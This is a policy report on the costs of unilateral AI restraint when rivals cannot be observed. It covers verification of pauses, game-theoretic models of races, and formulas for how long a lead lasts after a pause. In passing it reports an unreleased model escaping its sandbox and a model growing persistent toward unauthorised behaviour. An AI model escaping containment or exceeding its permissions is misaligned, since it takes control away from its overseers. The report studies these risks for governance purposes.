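# Costs of unilateral self-restraint in AI when rivals' constraints cannot be observed

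## What is self-restraint, and why does a hidden rival make it costly?

Self-restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that a company or state puts on its own development, deployment or use of AI without a binding agreement that others do the same. A company might pause training new models or keep a finished one off the market. A state might decline to build a certain kind of weapon. How much the company or state loses by limiting itself depends heavily on what its rivals do in the meantime, which they can often hide.

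Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest competitor and stops training stronger models so that it has time to fix safety problems in its existing ones. It cannot tell whether the competitor has stopped too. The gap stays at six months if the competitor has stopped, but otherwise it shrinks, and the developer may find out late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a similar case between two countries. In its scenario, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because most of the follower's progress comes from the leader's work and there is less to pick up as the gap narrows. These figures are illustrative inputs, not measurements, but they would give the developer perhaps a year to discover that its competitor is still training and to resume training itself.

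In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are usually at most a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, which quoted the announcement, asked how anyone could know that the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably blow the whistle. Neither commenter could check whether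 the pause was real, and a competitor deciding whether to slow down would have had much the same difficulty.

### The terms, and the security dilemma

The frontier means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, released or not. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run them. A covert programme is development that a rival hides from those who would object to it. Verification means the procedures one party uses to check whether another keeps a limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a party's declared computing is what the party claims, and that it has no undeclared large-scale computing. A covert programme would most likely use undeclared computing.

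The underlying theory is older than AI. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to respond. One example in the paper is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large threatened every state with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off, whatever Britain intended.

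Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, of cooperating while the other side does not, drives the dilemma more than anything else. The fear is weaker for a state that can survive a mistake and still have time to respond, because it can let the other side move first. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor had revealed its intentions, but Austria had strong powers all around it and would already have been in grave danger by then.

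A leader in AI that could watch its rival would risk little by stopping, since it could start again the day the rival did. If the rival advances in secret, the leader loses part of its lead before it knows to respond, and loses all of it if the secret advance goes on long enough.

### Four kinds of restraint

Outsiders can see some kinds of restraint much better than others. The easiest to see is not releasing a model, because customers know whether they have it. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company's head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", as the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. But a company can still use an unreleased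 model internally, for instance in research on its successor, so anyone who judges the frontier by product launches will place it too low.

A pause in training is harder to confirm. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Beaumont reported that in late September OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. Outsiders may barely be able to detect such a pause. Gan points out that companies use the same chips to serve customers and to research both stronger models and safety. A data centre can therefore be just as busy during a pause as before it.

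Slowing down, or pacing, is even harder to observe because it is a matter of degree. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. It does not mean halting training. To judge how much a company has slowed, an observer must compare its speed with the speed it would otherwise have had, which nobody can see, and informed people can disagree widely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay on the understanding that the company's other research continued. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. If that is about right, Anthropic gave up very little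 of its lead and gained very little time for safety.

The last kind of restraint, not using a system for some purpose, is usually the hardest to observe, since the same software can do both the permitted job and the forbidden one. Examples include limits on autonomous weapons and a rule that Anthropic adopted as an experiment in November 2026. As Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, the company waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before applying it to research on making future models more capable. Only someone inside the company could tell whether it follows this rule. Yet Lifland expects the waiting period, though harder to observe, to matter more than the six-week delay. If the company kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about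 two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

### What the restrained actor may lose and gain

The most direct loss is competitive position, and most of the other losses follow from it. A company that trains or releases later sells later. Lotz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and that they did so as both headed for share offerings that might break records. OpenAI then postponed its offering, saying it would not go public in 2026 while its safety efforts continued (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Amodei claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts only part of this, writing in *On Dario's Second Pacing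 the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

Self-restraint could drive staff away or attract them. Researchers who want to work on the strongest systems may leave a company that stops building them. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports that many recruits choose the company because of some responsible practice. He is describing his own company's appeal, however, and his claim is about responsible practices in general, which demand less of a company than a long pause.

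For states, the stakes include military security and influence over standards. In its 2026 scenarios for competition between the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, which would let them shape the rules and norms that govern it. A country that falls behind would presumably have less say. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025 that AI's great economic and military value gives both countries reason to keep pushing ahead unless there is very strong evidence of danger. He also called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct".

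Self-restraint also lowers the risk of accidents, which has to be weighed against these costs. Gan's model has two sources of danger: using a powerful system, and training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes the danger of training for as long as it lasts, and safety research done during the pause makes later systems less dangerous both to train and to use. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race, 29 percent when only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent when both pause for 12 months.

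The absolute figures mean little because they rest on a deliberately pessimistic input, but the comparison between them is more informative. In this scenario, a one-sided pause achieves nearly as much as a mutual pause of the same length, but a mutual pause can last longer. A leader pausing alone must restart by month 12 or lose its lead. If two countries both stop for 24 months, the figure falls to 7 percent.

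But the result assumes that whichever country first builds AI better than human scientists in every field ends the danger from both programmes, for example by some defensive intervention. Without that assumption, the 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, because the follower still has to go through its own dangerous period. Baker and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they warn that one-sided compliance can handicap the careful party while doing little to reduce the risk. One developer's precautions don't protect anyone from a rival's carelessly built system if that system can escape control and cause global damage.

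Restraint also gives developers more time for safety work, but Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore thinks no American slowdown could provide enough time unless China slowed down as well.

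Restraint may also make rivals less afraid. Jervis observed that a state that can tolerate some cheating can keep fewer arms, and so gives its neighbours less cause for alarm. Similarly, Lifland wants the United States to pause partly to show China that it is serious. But restraint reassures rivals only if they can see it. A developer that has really stopped but cannot prove it bears all the disadvantages of stopping and may leave its rival just as frightened as before.

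### Companies and states

Companies competing under one government are in a different position from rival states, because the government can inspect them all, order them to slow down and punish those that cheat. Even without an order, a company can let outsiders examine it. Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Amodei compares this arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Agreements among companies to limit their pace are harder, and Amodei expects some would need government support to be legal.

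Unlike companies, states have no authority above them, and they have more to lose. A company that falls behind loses customers and may fail, but in Jervis's account, a state that others exploit may ultimately lose its sovereignty. Companies have less time to correct a mistake, however, because by Amodei's figures the American lead over China is longer than the lead of one American company over the next.

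The two cases overlap because a country's lead is the lead of its best companies. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that American and Chinese lawmakers both seemed to be retreating from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other country. If a company slows down to be careful, its own government may urge it to speed up.

### Two errors and one condition

An actor that cannot see what its rival is doing can make two mistakes. It can hold back while the rival advances, or it can race against a rival that has stopped or never started. Discussion of AI focuses mostly on the first mistake, and Jervis quotes an old example of the same emphasis. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, compared the outcomes if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. It favoured building, but left out the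 possibility that neither would build.

Needless racing costs money, adds accident risk, and can frighten the other side into racing too. It is also harder to recognize as a mistake than needless restraint. A state that wrongly held back will eventually face the rival's new system, but one that wrongly raced may take the rival's late response as proof that it was right. Whether restraint can be rational under this uncertainty depends on payoffs and beliefs, while surviving it depends on how much time the state has to respond.

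Two delays matter here. The detection delay runs from the start of a secret advance to a finding that decision makers accept, which may come well after the first suspicion. The restart delay runs from that finding until the restrained actor is again developing at full speed. Together they must fit inside the catch-up time, the time that a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. (This differs from the raw lead, the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now: in Gan's scenario the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time 12.) The condition, which Gan states for a pause agreement but which applies just as well to a leader that stops alone, is:

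**Restraint is safe for as long as detection delay plus restart delay is shorter than the rival's catch-up time.**

If a rival needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, and the leader takes seven months to establish that the rival is advancing and two more to restart, the leader resumes with three months to spare. If establishing this takes eleven months, the rival has been ahead for a month by the time the leader is back at full speed. "Safe" here means only that the leader resumes before the rival catches up. The leader may still fall behind later if it then moves too slowly, and the rival's own system may still cause an accident.

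A pause with a fixed end date is easier to defend, because the leader restarts on that date whether or not it has detected a rival. In Gan's version of the condition, the exposure lasts only for the response time or the remainder of the pause, whichever is shorter. Anthropic's delay, if it ended after six weeks, would have been safe against any competitor that needed more than six weeks to catch up, even if Anthropic had detected nothing. OpenAI's September pause had no announced end date, so its safety against a hidden rival depended on how quickly OpenAI could detect the rival and restart.

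## Can restraint be rational without knowing what the rival does?

An actor that cannot see its rival has to act on a guess, and simple game theory can show how confident the guess must be before holding back makes sense. Suppose two developers, or two states, each choose once between holding back and advancing, without seeing the other's choice. The letters in the table represent the value of each outcome to the actor making the choice.

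| | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Actor holds back | C | S |
| Actor advances | T | R |

C is the actor's payoff when both sides hold back, R when both race, T when only the actor advances, and S when only the rival advances.

Let p be the probability, in the actor's own estimate, that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth pC + (1 − p)S on average, and advancing is worth pT + (1 − p)R. In a trust dilemma, C exceeds T and R exceeds S, so the actor wants to do whatever the rival does. Comparing the two averages shows that it should hold back if

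**p ≥ (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S)).**

R − S is the actor's loss from holding back while the rival advances, and C − T is its loss from racing against a rival that would have held back. The larger the first loss is relative to the second, the more confident the actor must be that the rival will hold back. With C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, the losses are 2 and 1, so the actor should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least two thirds likely to do the same. Anything that reduces the harm of being overtaken lowers this threshold. For instance, if the actor could discover the rival's advance early enough to limit the damage, S might rise from 0 to 1, and the threshold would fall to one half.

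The rival faces the same problem. It may prefer mutual restraint and still race because it sees only a 60 percent chance that the actor will hold back.

In a prisoners' dilemma, restraint isn't rational even for an actor that is certain its rival will hold back. If T in the example rises from 3 to 5, advancing alone becomes better than mutual restraint. The actor then gets 1 more by advancing than by holding back if the rival holds back, and 2 more if it doesn't. Watching the rival would help only if the game were repeated for long enough that each side could punish the other for advancing.

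The opposite case is an actor for which a race is worse than being overtaken. Suppose R is −5, with C = 4, T = 3 and S = 0. Now the actor loses by advancing whatever the rival does, and it has no need to observe anything. (If S exceeds R but T also exceeds C, the game is the one called chicken, and the actor should hold back only if it thinks the rival is likely to advance.)

### Which game does AI resemble?

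The case for racing usually rests on the belief that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task, wins permanently. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects superintelligence to give its owner "a decisive military advantage" and complete dominance over everyone else. On this view, S is about as bad as an outcome can be. But this shows only that R exceeds S, which is true in both a trust dilemma and a prisoners' dilemma. The two games differ in whether advancing alone is better than mutual restraint. Someone who expects the winner to control its superintelligence and use it well will probably think advancing alone is better.

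Katzke and Futerman accept the military premise and argue that it makes winning dangerous too. A state on the verge of overpowering everyone else gives its nuclear-armed rivals a reason to attack first. A system that can defeat the armies of great powers would also gravely endanger its own makers if they lost control of it, and progress sudden enough to give one state such a lead leaves little time to learn how to control the system. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's courts and legislature. If all this is right, T falls below C and the game is a trust dilemma.

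In the paper's illustrative example, the payoffs are C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0 (taking the column player's payoff as the first in each pair, since otherwise the table would not describe a trust dilemma). Restraint is then rational if the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine, which supports the paper's claim that verification could be far from perfect. But another example in the paper requires much more trust. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. The paper counts a Chinese superintelligence as just as bad as losing control, and concludes that the United States would go ahead. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it was at least 90 percent sure that China would too.

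That example leaves out war and domestic tyranny, which Katzke and Futerman would call its flaw. Still, the required confidence ranges from 11 to 90 percent depending on the assumed size of the dangers, which no one has measured.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the dependence explicit. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that hits both, and the model expresses the cost of this catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Take two evenly matched states in a contest where the winner gets everything and luck plays a small part. From the paper's formulas one can calculate that:

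- below a cost of about 1.6, each state does better by racing whatever the other does;
- between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma;
- above about 8.9, each does better by pausing whatever the other does.

Within the middle range, the belief needed for restraint falls from about 79 percent at a cost of 2 to about 31 percent at a cost of 4.

Suppose one side leads, and its advantage is somewhat larger than what a rival can gain by cutting safety (0.2 against 0.15 in the model's units). The leader should then pause, whatever the rival does, once the cost passes about 1.4. The laggard will race against a paused leader until the cost reaches about 3.6. Between these figures, it is rational for the leader to pause even though it can predict that the laggard will exploit the pause.

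These results depend on the model's odd assumption that a paused state can still win. Such a state works slowly and with full precautions, and it has an 18 percent chance of winning if it is level with a racing rival. If a paused state could not win, how bad a catastrophe would be would not affect its decision, because the racing rival would impose the same 15 percent risk whether or not the state raced too. The state would therefore always do better to join the race.

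Tan (2025) finds the same cancellation in a model of competing firms in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. As *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains, the leader and the follower expect the same loss from a catastrophe, so the loss does not affect whether a firm prefers to lead or to follow. Tan's firms therefore race even when they expect the project to lose money after accounting for the danger. Tan calls the range of conditions where this happens the "suicide region".

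A large shared danger makes mutual restraint more attractive than advancing alone, which can turn a prisoners' dilemma into a trust dilemma. But holding back against a rival that is certain to advance is sensible only if a second racer adds to the danger, perhaps by making the first one hurry or because both will end up running unsafe systems. The second racer matters a great deal in Gan's model of a pause, where a leader stopping alone greatly reduced the risk.

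All of these models assume that somebody eventually wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

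Whether the firms pace themselves or race depends on the disaster rate λ, the constant rate that would be as harmful as the changing risk of an endless race. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but all-out racing cannot. Between these cutoffs, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. With g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

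Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with these values and λ = 0.9. A firm with a small lead slows down until its rival, which never slows, has caught up, and then resumes racing. It earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, so one-sided restraint is a small mistake here. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, because the safe period is worth more than the lead it gives up.

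The cost is this low because a firm that gives up its lead loses only some profit. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but a government that expects the loser to be at the winner's mercy would not accept that its losses would be so limited. The most important disagreement is therefore probably over whether the race has a finish line. If it has none, an actor that holds back by mistake loses little, so restraint can be rational even for an actor that is fairly unsure what its rival is doing.

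The answer may also change over time. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the danger they perceive, and argue from expert warnings, opinion polls and new government institutions that this perception is rising. A state that thinks catastrophe unlikely is in a prisoners' dilemma and will advance whatever its rival does, while a more worried state may be in a trust dilemma. An actor estimating p is therefore largely guessing how dangerous its rival believes AI to be.

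### Does it help to know how far the rival has got?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, better information about a rival does not necessarily make everyone safer. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

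For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both know everything. Private knowledge is less risky than public knowledge because only weak teams then skimp on precautions, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. With public knowledge, two strong teams can discover that they are evenly matched, which gives both a reason to drop their precautions.

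The result does not always hold, even in this model. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less than risk-taking, the risk is 78 percent with private knowledge and 67 percent with public knowledge. Complete ignorance is still the safest at 50 percent, but it is hardly available any more to a company that constantly tests its own models. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 came close to it, since teams knew their resources but had no idea how hard the problem was.

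Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They add a measure, decisiveness, of how reliably better performance leads to victory. When decisiveness is zero, the outcome is pure luck, and as it approaches infinity, their model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state gains more by cutting corners.

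Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge helps. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness exceeds about 6. That is a high threshold, because at 6 a state level with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 95 percent by giving up half of the maximum precautions. In races where luck matters more, public knowledge is safer because a state that learns it is far behind stops trying so hard, and two states that learn they are level gain less from recklessness.

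AI's place on this scale is unclear. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and low when nobody knows what will work. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast quite well how much longer the bomb would take, and it shifted its effort from safety to speed. Frontier AI, where developers mostly improve known methods and add compute, looks more like the later stage. If so, the warning of Armstrong and colleagues may apply to AI after all.

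Fudenberg and Koh seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In one version of their model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result after a fixed lag, so the firm can race unseen and build a lead before its rival reacts. When disaster risk is low, pacing fails however short the lag. When risk is moderate, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. When risk is high, pacing survives any lag, because a firm would not want to race even unobserved. Transparency can therefore only help pacing in this model.

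The two results concern different kinds of knowledge, so they conflict less than they appear to. In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, a state learns how strong its rival is and then makes a single decision about safety, with no later chance to reward or punish the rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms start level, learn whether the rival is still keeping to a slow pace, and can respond by racing. A state that knows its rival is close may be tempted to sprint, but it has a reason not to if it knows the rival will notice. An inspector who could confirm that a rival had paused, without revealing how good its models were, would therefore provide the more useful kind of knowledge. Timing may also matter. In Tan's model, verification slows the race during development but makes the last stage, when one side might break out, less stable.

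### Two reasons to hold back without verification

Some arguments for restraint try not to rely on knowing what the rival does. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a deal in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager note that only nine of about 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so, though they credit alliances as well as this exchange.

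The leader can more credibly persuade the laggard to stay out of the race by sharing technology than by paying it. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to race effectively, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep sharing and the laggard has a reason to believe that it will.

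When the rewards of coming first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. But Stafford and Trager find that it can hold even when the leader or the laggard cannot fully observe whether the other is complying. One reason is that a leader can hide a discovery only by not selling products based on it, which makes hiding expensive.

The sharing that makes the deal credible also makes covert cheating more dangerous to the leader. It shortens the time the laggard needs to catch up, and that time protects the leader if the laggard is secretly still in the race. The leader would have to choose carefully what to share, for example giving away safety methods or finished applications but keeping the techniques for training stronger models.

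A laggard may also hold back without any deal. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader whose rival is far behind therefore has reason to set p fairly high. It also has reason not to stop for too long, because letting the laggard catch up may end that restraint.

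Restraint could also be rational as a way to avoid war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the danger that a rival attacks the United States to prevent it from gaining overwhelming power through AI. To reduce this danger, the United States would limit how it used that power and convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. This could be in America's interest whatever its rivals were developing, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging even for a country that was likely to win it.

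In Patell and Guest's model, the rival can attack early and suffer the losses of a war, or wait and risk a much greater loss if America turns out to be aggressive. The rival will wait as long as it thinks the probability of American aggression is lower than the loss from war divided by the loss from subjection. If war is a quarter as bad as subjection, the rival attacks when it puts that probability above 25 percent. Lowering its estimate from 30 to 20 percent would then keep the peace, although the rival would still be far from reassured. They consider this uncertainty more realistic than a case in which the rival is sure that America will gain such power and wants to abuse it.

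An aggressive state has a strong incentive to imitate a peaceful one until it is strong enough to strike. Spending money to prove good intentions achieves little, since the aggressive state would be willing to spend it too. A public pledge works in the model only if the penalty for breaking it would outweigh the gains from domination, and a country that dominated the world might care little about its reputation. Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit, in which America would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked. They call this speculative, and admit that a state powerful enough to overrun its rivals might be able to take the chips back.

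The argument still requires observation. America would not have to know what China was building, but China would have to believe that American systems could not or would not help subjugate it, and that America had no secret systems. Patell and Guest think both claims would be hard to verify, and checking for secret systems might require China to track large amounts of computing inside the United States.

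## How long does a lead last after its holder stops?

If a developer stops while a rival keeps working, its lead shrinks as fast as the rival advances. That speed depends partly on the developer, because the rival makes some of its progress through its own research and the rest through diffusion: reading the developer's papers, hiring its staff, training on its models' outputs or stealing from it.

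Gan turns this into a formula. Let G be the gap in capability when the leader stops, a the distance the follower covers each month by its own research, and δ the fraction of the remaining gap that it closes each month by diffusion. The follower starts at a speed of a + δG and slows towards a as the gap closes. Since the leader is not moving, the gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed, and after t months it is

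(G + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

**T\* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a.**

The ratio u is the progress the follower gets from the leader through diffusion divided by the progress it gets from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower is getting four times as much progress from the leader as from its own work.

A follower that had been keeping pace was moving at a + δG, so the raw lead was G/(a + δG) months. The follower would catch up in that time if it held its speed, but it slows because diffusion fades as the gap closes. Catch-up time divided by raw lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which equals 1 when there is no diffusion and grows without limit as diffusion becomes more important.

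If the raw lead is six months and the gap is 100 points, the follower starts at 16.7 points a month. For the catch-up to take 12 months, u must be about 3.9, so 13.3 of those points come from diffusion and only 3.4 from the follower's own research. After six months, when a follower at constant speed would have caught up, 31 points remain. The follower's speed has fallen to 7.5 points a month and continues to fall, so closing the rest of the gap takes another six months.

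Without diffusion, a follower that had been keeping pace needs only six months to close a six-month lead. The lead therefore lasts longer against a rival that mostly copies than against one that does its own research. In Gan's fuller model, it lasts only 4.4 months if the follower copies nothing and has as much compute as the leader, because the follower now has more compute than the leader had when it covered the same ground. By the same calculation, a three-month lead over an equally equipped rival lasts about two and a half months. This is closer to the situation between two leading American companies.

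### Where the 12 months come from

Gan took both figures from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project dated August 2026. The Project judged that America led China by about four to eight months, and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, since much Chinese progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan chose a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress would have to come from the leader.

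The model shows what would have to be true for a halted leader to have a year before rivals catch up, but it cannot confirm that the leader has that long. If Gan had started from a raw lead of four months and kept the 12-month catch-up, the simple formula would have put diffusion at 94 percent. With a raw lead of eight months, it would have been 58 percent.

Other assumptions include that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, that research becomes ten times as fast by the end of the period modelled, and that installed compute doubles every six months in both countries. That rate of compute growth may be too fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that additions to the world's AI computing capacity double every nine months.

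Gan's least plausible assumption may be how weak the follower is. To get a catch-up time of one year, Gan has to assume that the follower's own research moves only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, or roughly seven to one. If China used its compute as well as America does, Gan's figures for stronger followers imply that it would catch up in about eight months, with diffusion supplying around half of its progress. The comparison is crude, since neither country devotes all its chips to frontier research and Chinese companies also rent computing abroad. But it suggests that a year is somewhat too long an estimate for closing a six-month lead.

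### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows down without stopping may never lose its lead. Suppose it advances at a steady speed v. Its progress widens the gap while the follower's research and diffusion narrow it, and the gap settles towards (v − a)/δ, where a is the speed of the follower's own research. The follower never overtakes if v is at least a, but eventually does if v is lower, unless the leader finishes first. In the example above, a is 3.4 points a month, or about a fifth of the leader's normal speed.

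A leader that intends to pause at some especially dangerous point uses up part of that pause by slowing down beforehand, even if it stays ahead. At half speed, the leader in the example keeps its lead indefinitely, but after a year it could safely stop for only about eight months instead of 12, and eventually for less than seven. At a quarter of its normal speed it still keeps its lead, but after long enough at that speed, the follower could draw level within about a month and a half of a stop.

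In the full model, the leader can cut the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 50 percent to just under 1 percent and remain ahead. This result again depends on the follower being very weak. If the follower's research were worth a tenth of the leader's compute, the leader would need to keep about 5 percent of its compute on capability research.

Slowing down at the wrong time can also increase the danger to everyone. Gan simulates the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The follower races throughout. The rules that the leader's government might impose include a monthly risk ceiling, which slows companies just enough to keep the estimated danger below a cap, and an R&D-model lag, which lets them use only older models for AI research. Anthropic's 14-day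 waiting period is a very mild form of this lag, and the AI Futures Project suggested a lag of nine months.

If the leader's systems were the only ones in the world, the ceiling would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag would lower it to 68 percent. When a follower is racing, both raise the global probability. The table divides that probability by whose systems cause the catastrophe, with rounded figures.

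| Leader's policy | Global probability | From leader's systems | From follower's systems | Shortest catch-up time along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 9.9 months |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 1.5 months |
| R&D-model lag | 87% | 51% | 36% | 3.9 months |
| Fixed shares: 5% of compute to capability research, 25% to safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 4.5 months |

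The ceiling and the lag make the leader's own systems safer, but they slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower catches up at that point, having built up safety knowledge at only half the leader's normal rate, and the world then has two very dangerous programmes instead of one. Fixed shares spread the delay over the whole period, but they can also be too strict. If the leader cuts research to 0.85 percent of its compute, it takes 47 months to finish, and the global probability is 67 percent, nearly all of it from the follower.

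This is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which thinks a risk cap would be the best regime if governments could run it competently. It favors slowing down late because the danger is greatest then and the AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. It concedes that spending more time at lower capability levels might be better if companies cannot prevent theft and copying.

The increase in risk also depends on Gan's assumption that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both. Without that assumption, the probability of catastrophe is 99 percent in the race, 99 percent under the ceiling and 97 percent under the lag, so the two rules do little or nothing to reduce the risk but don't increase it.

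### The measured gaps

Measurements of the lead mostly compare released models, and their results differ. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each one, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

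Such figures grow by a day every day until a new release resets them. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew daily after that.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Using data up to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, at the level closed models had reached in hacking and other cyber skills six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had put the general lag of open-weight models at four months.

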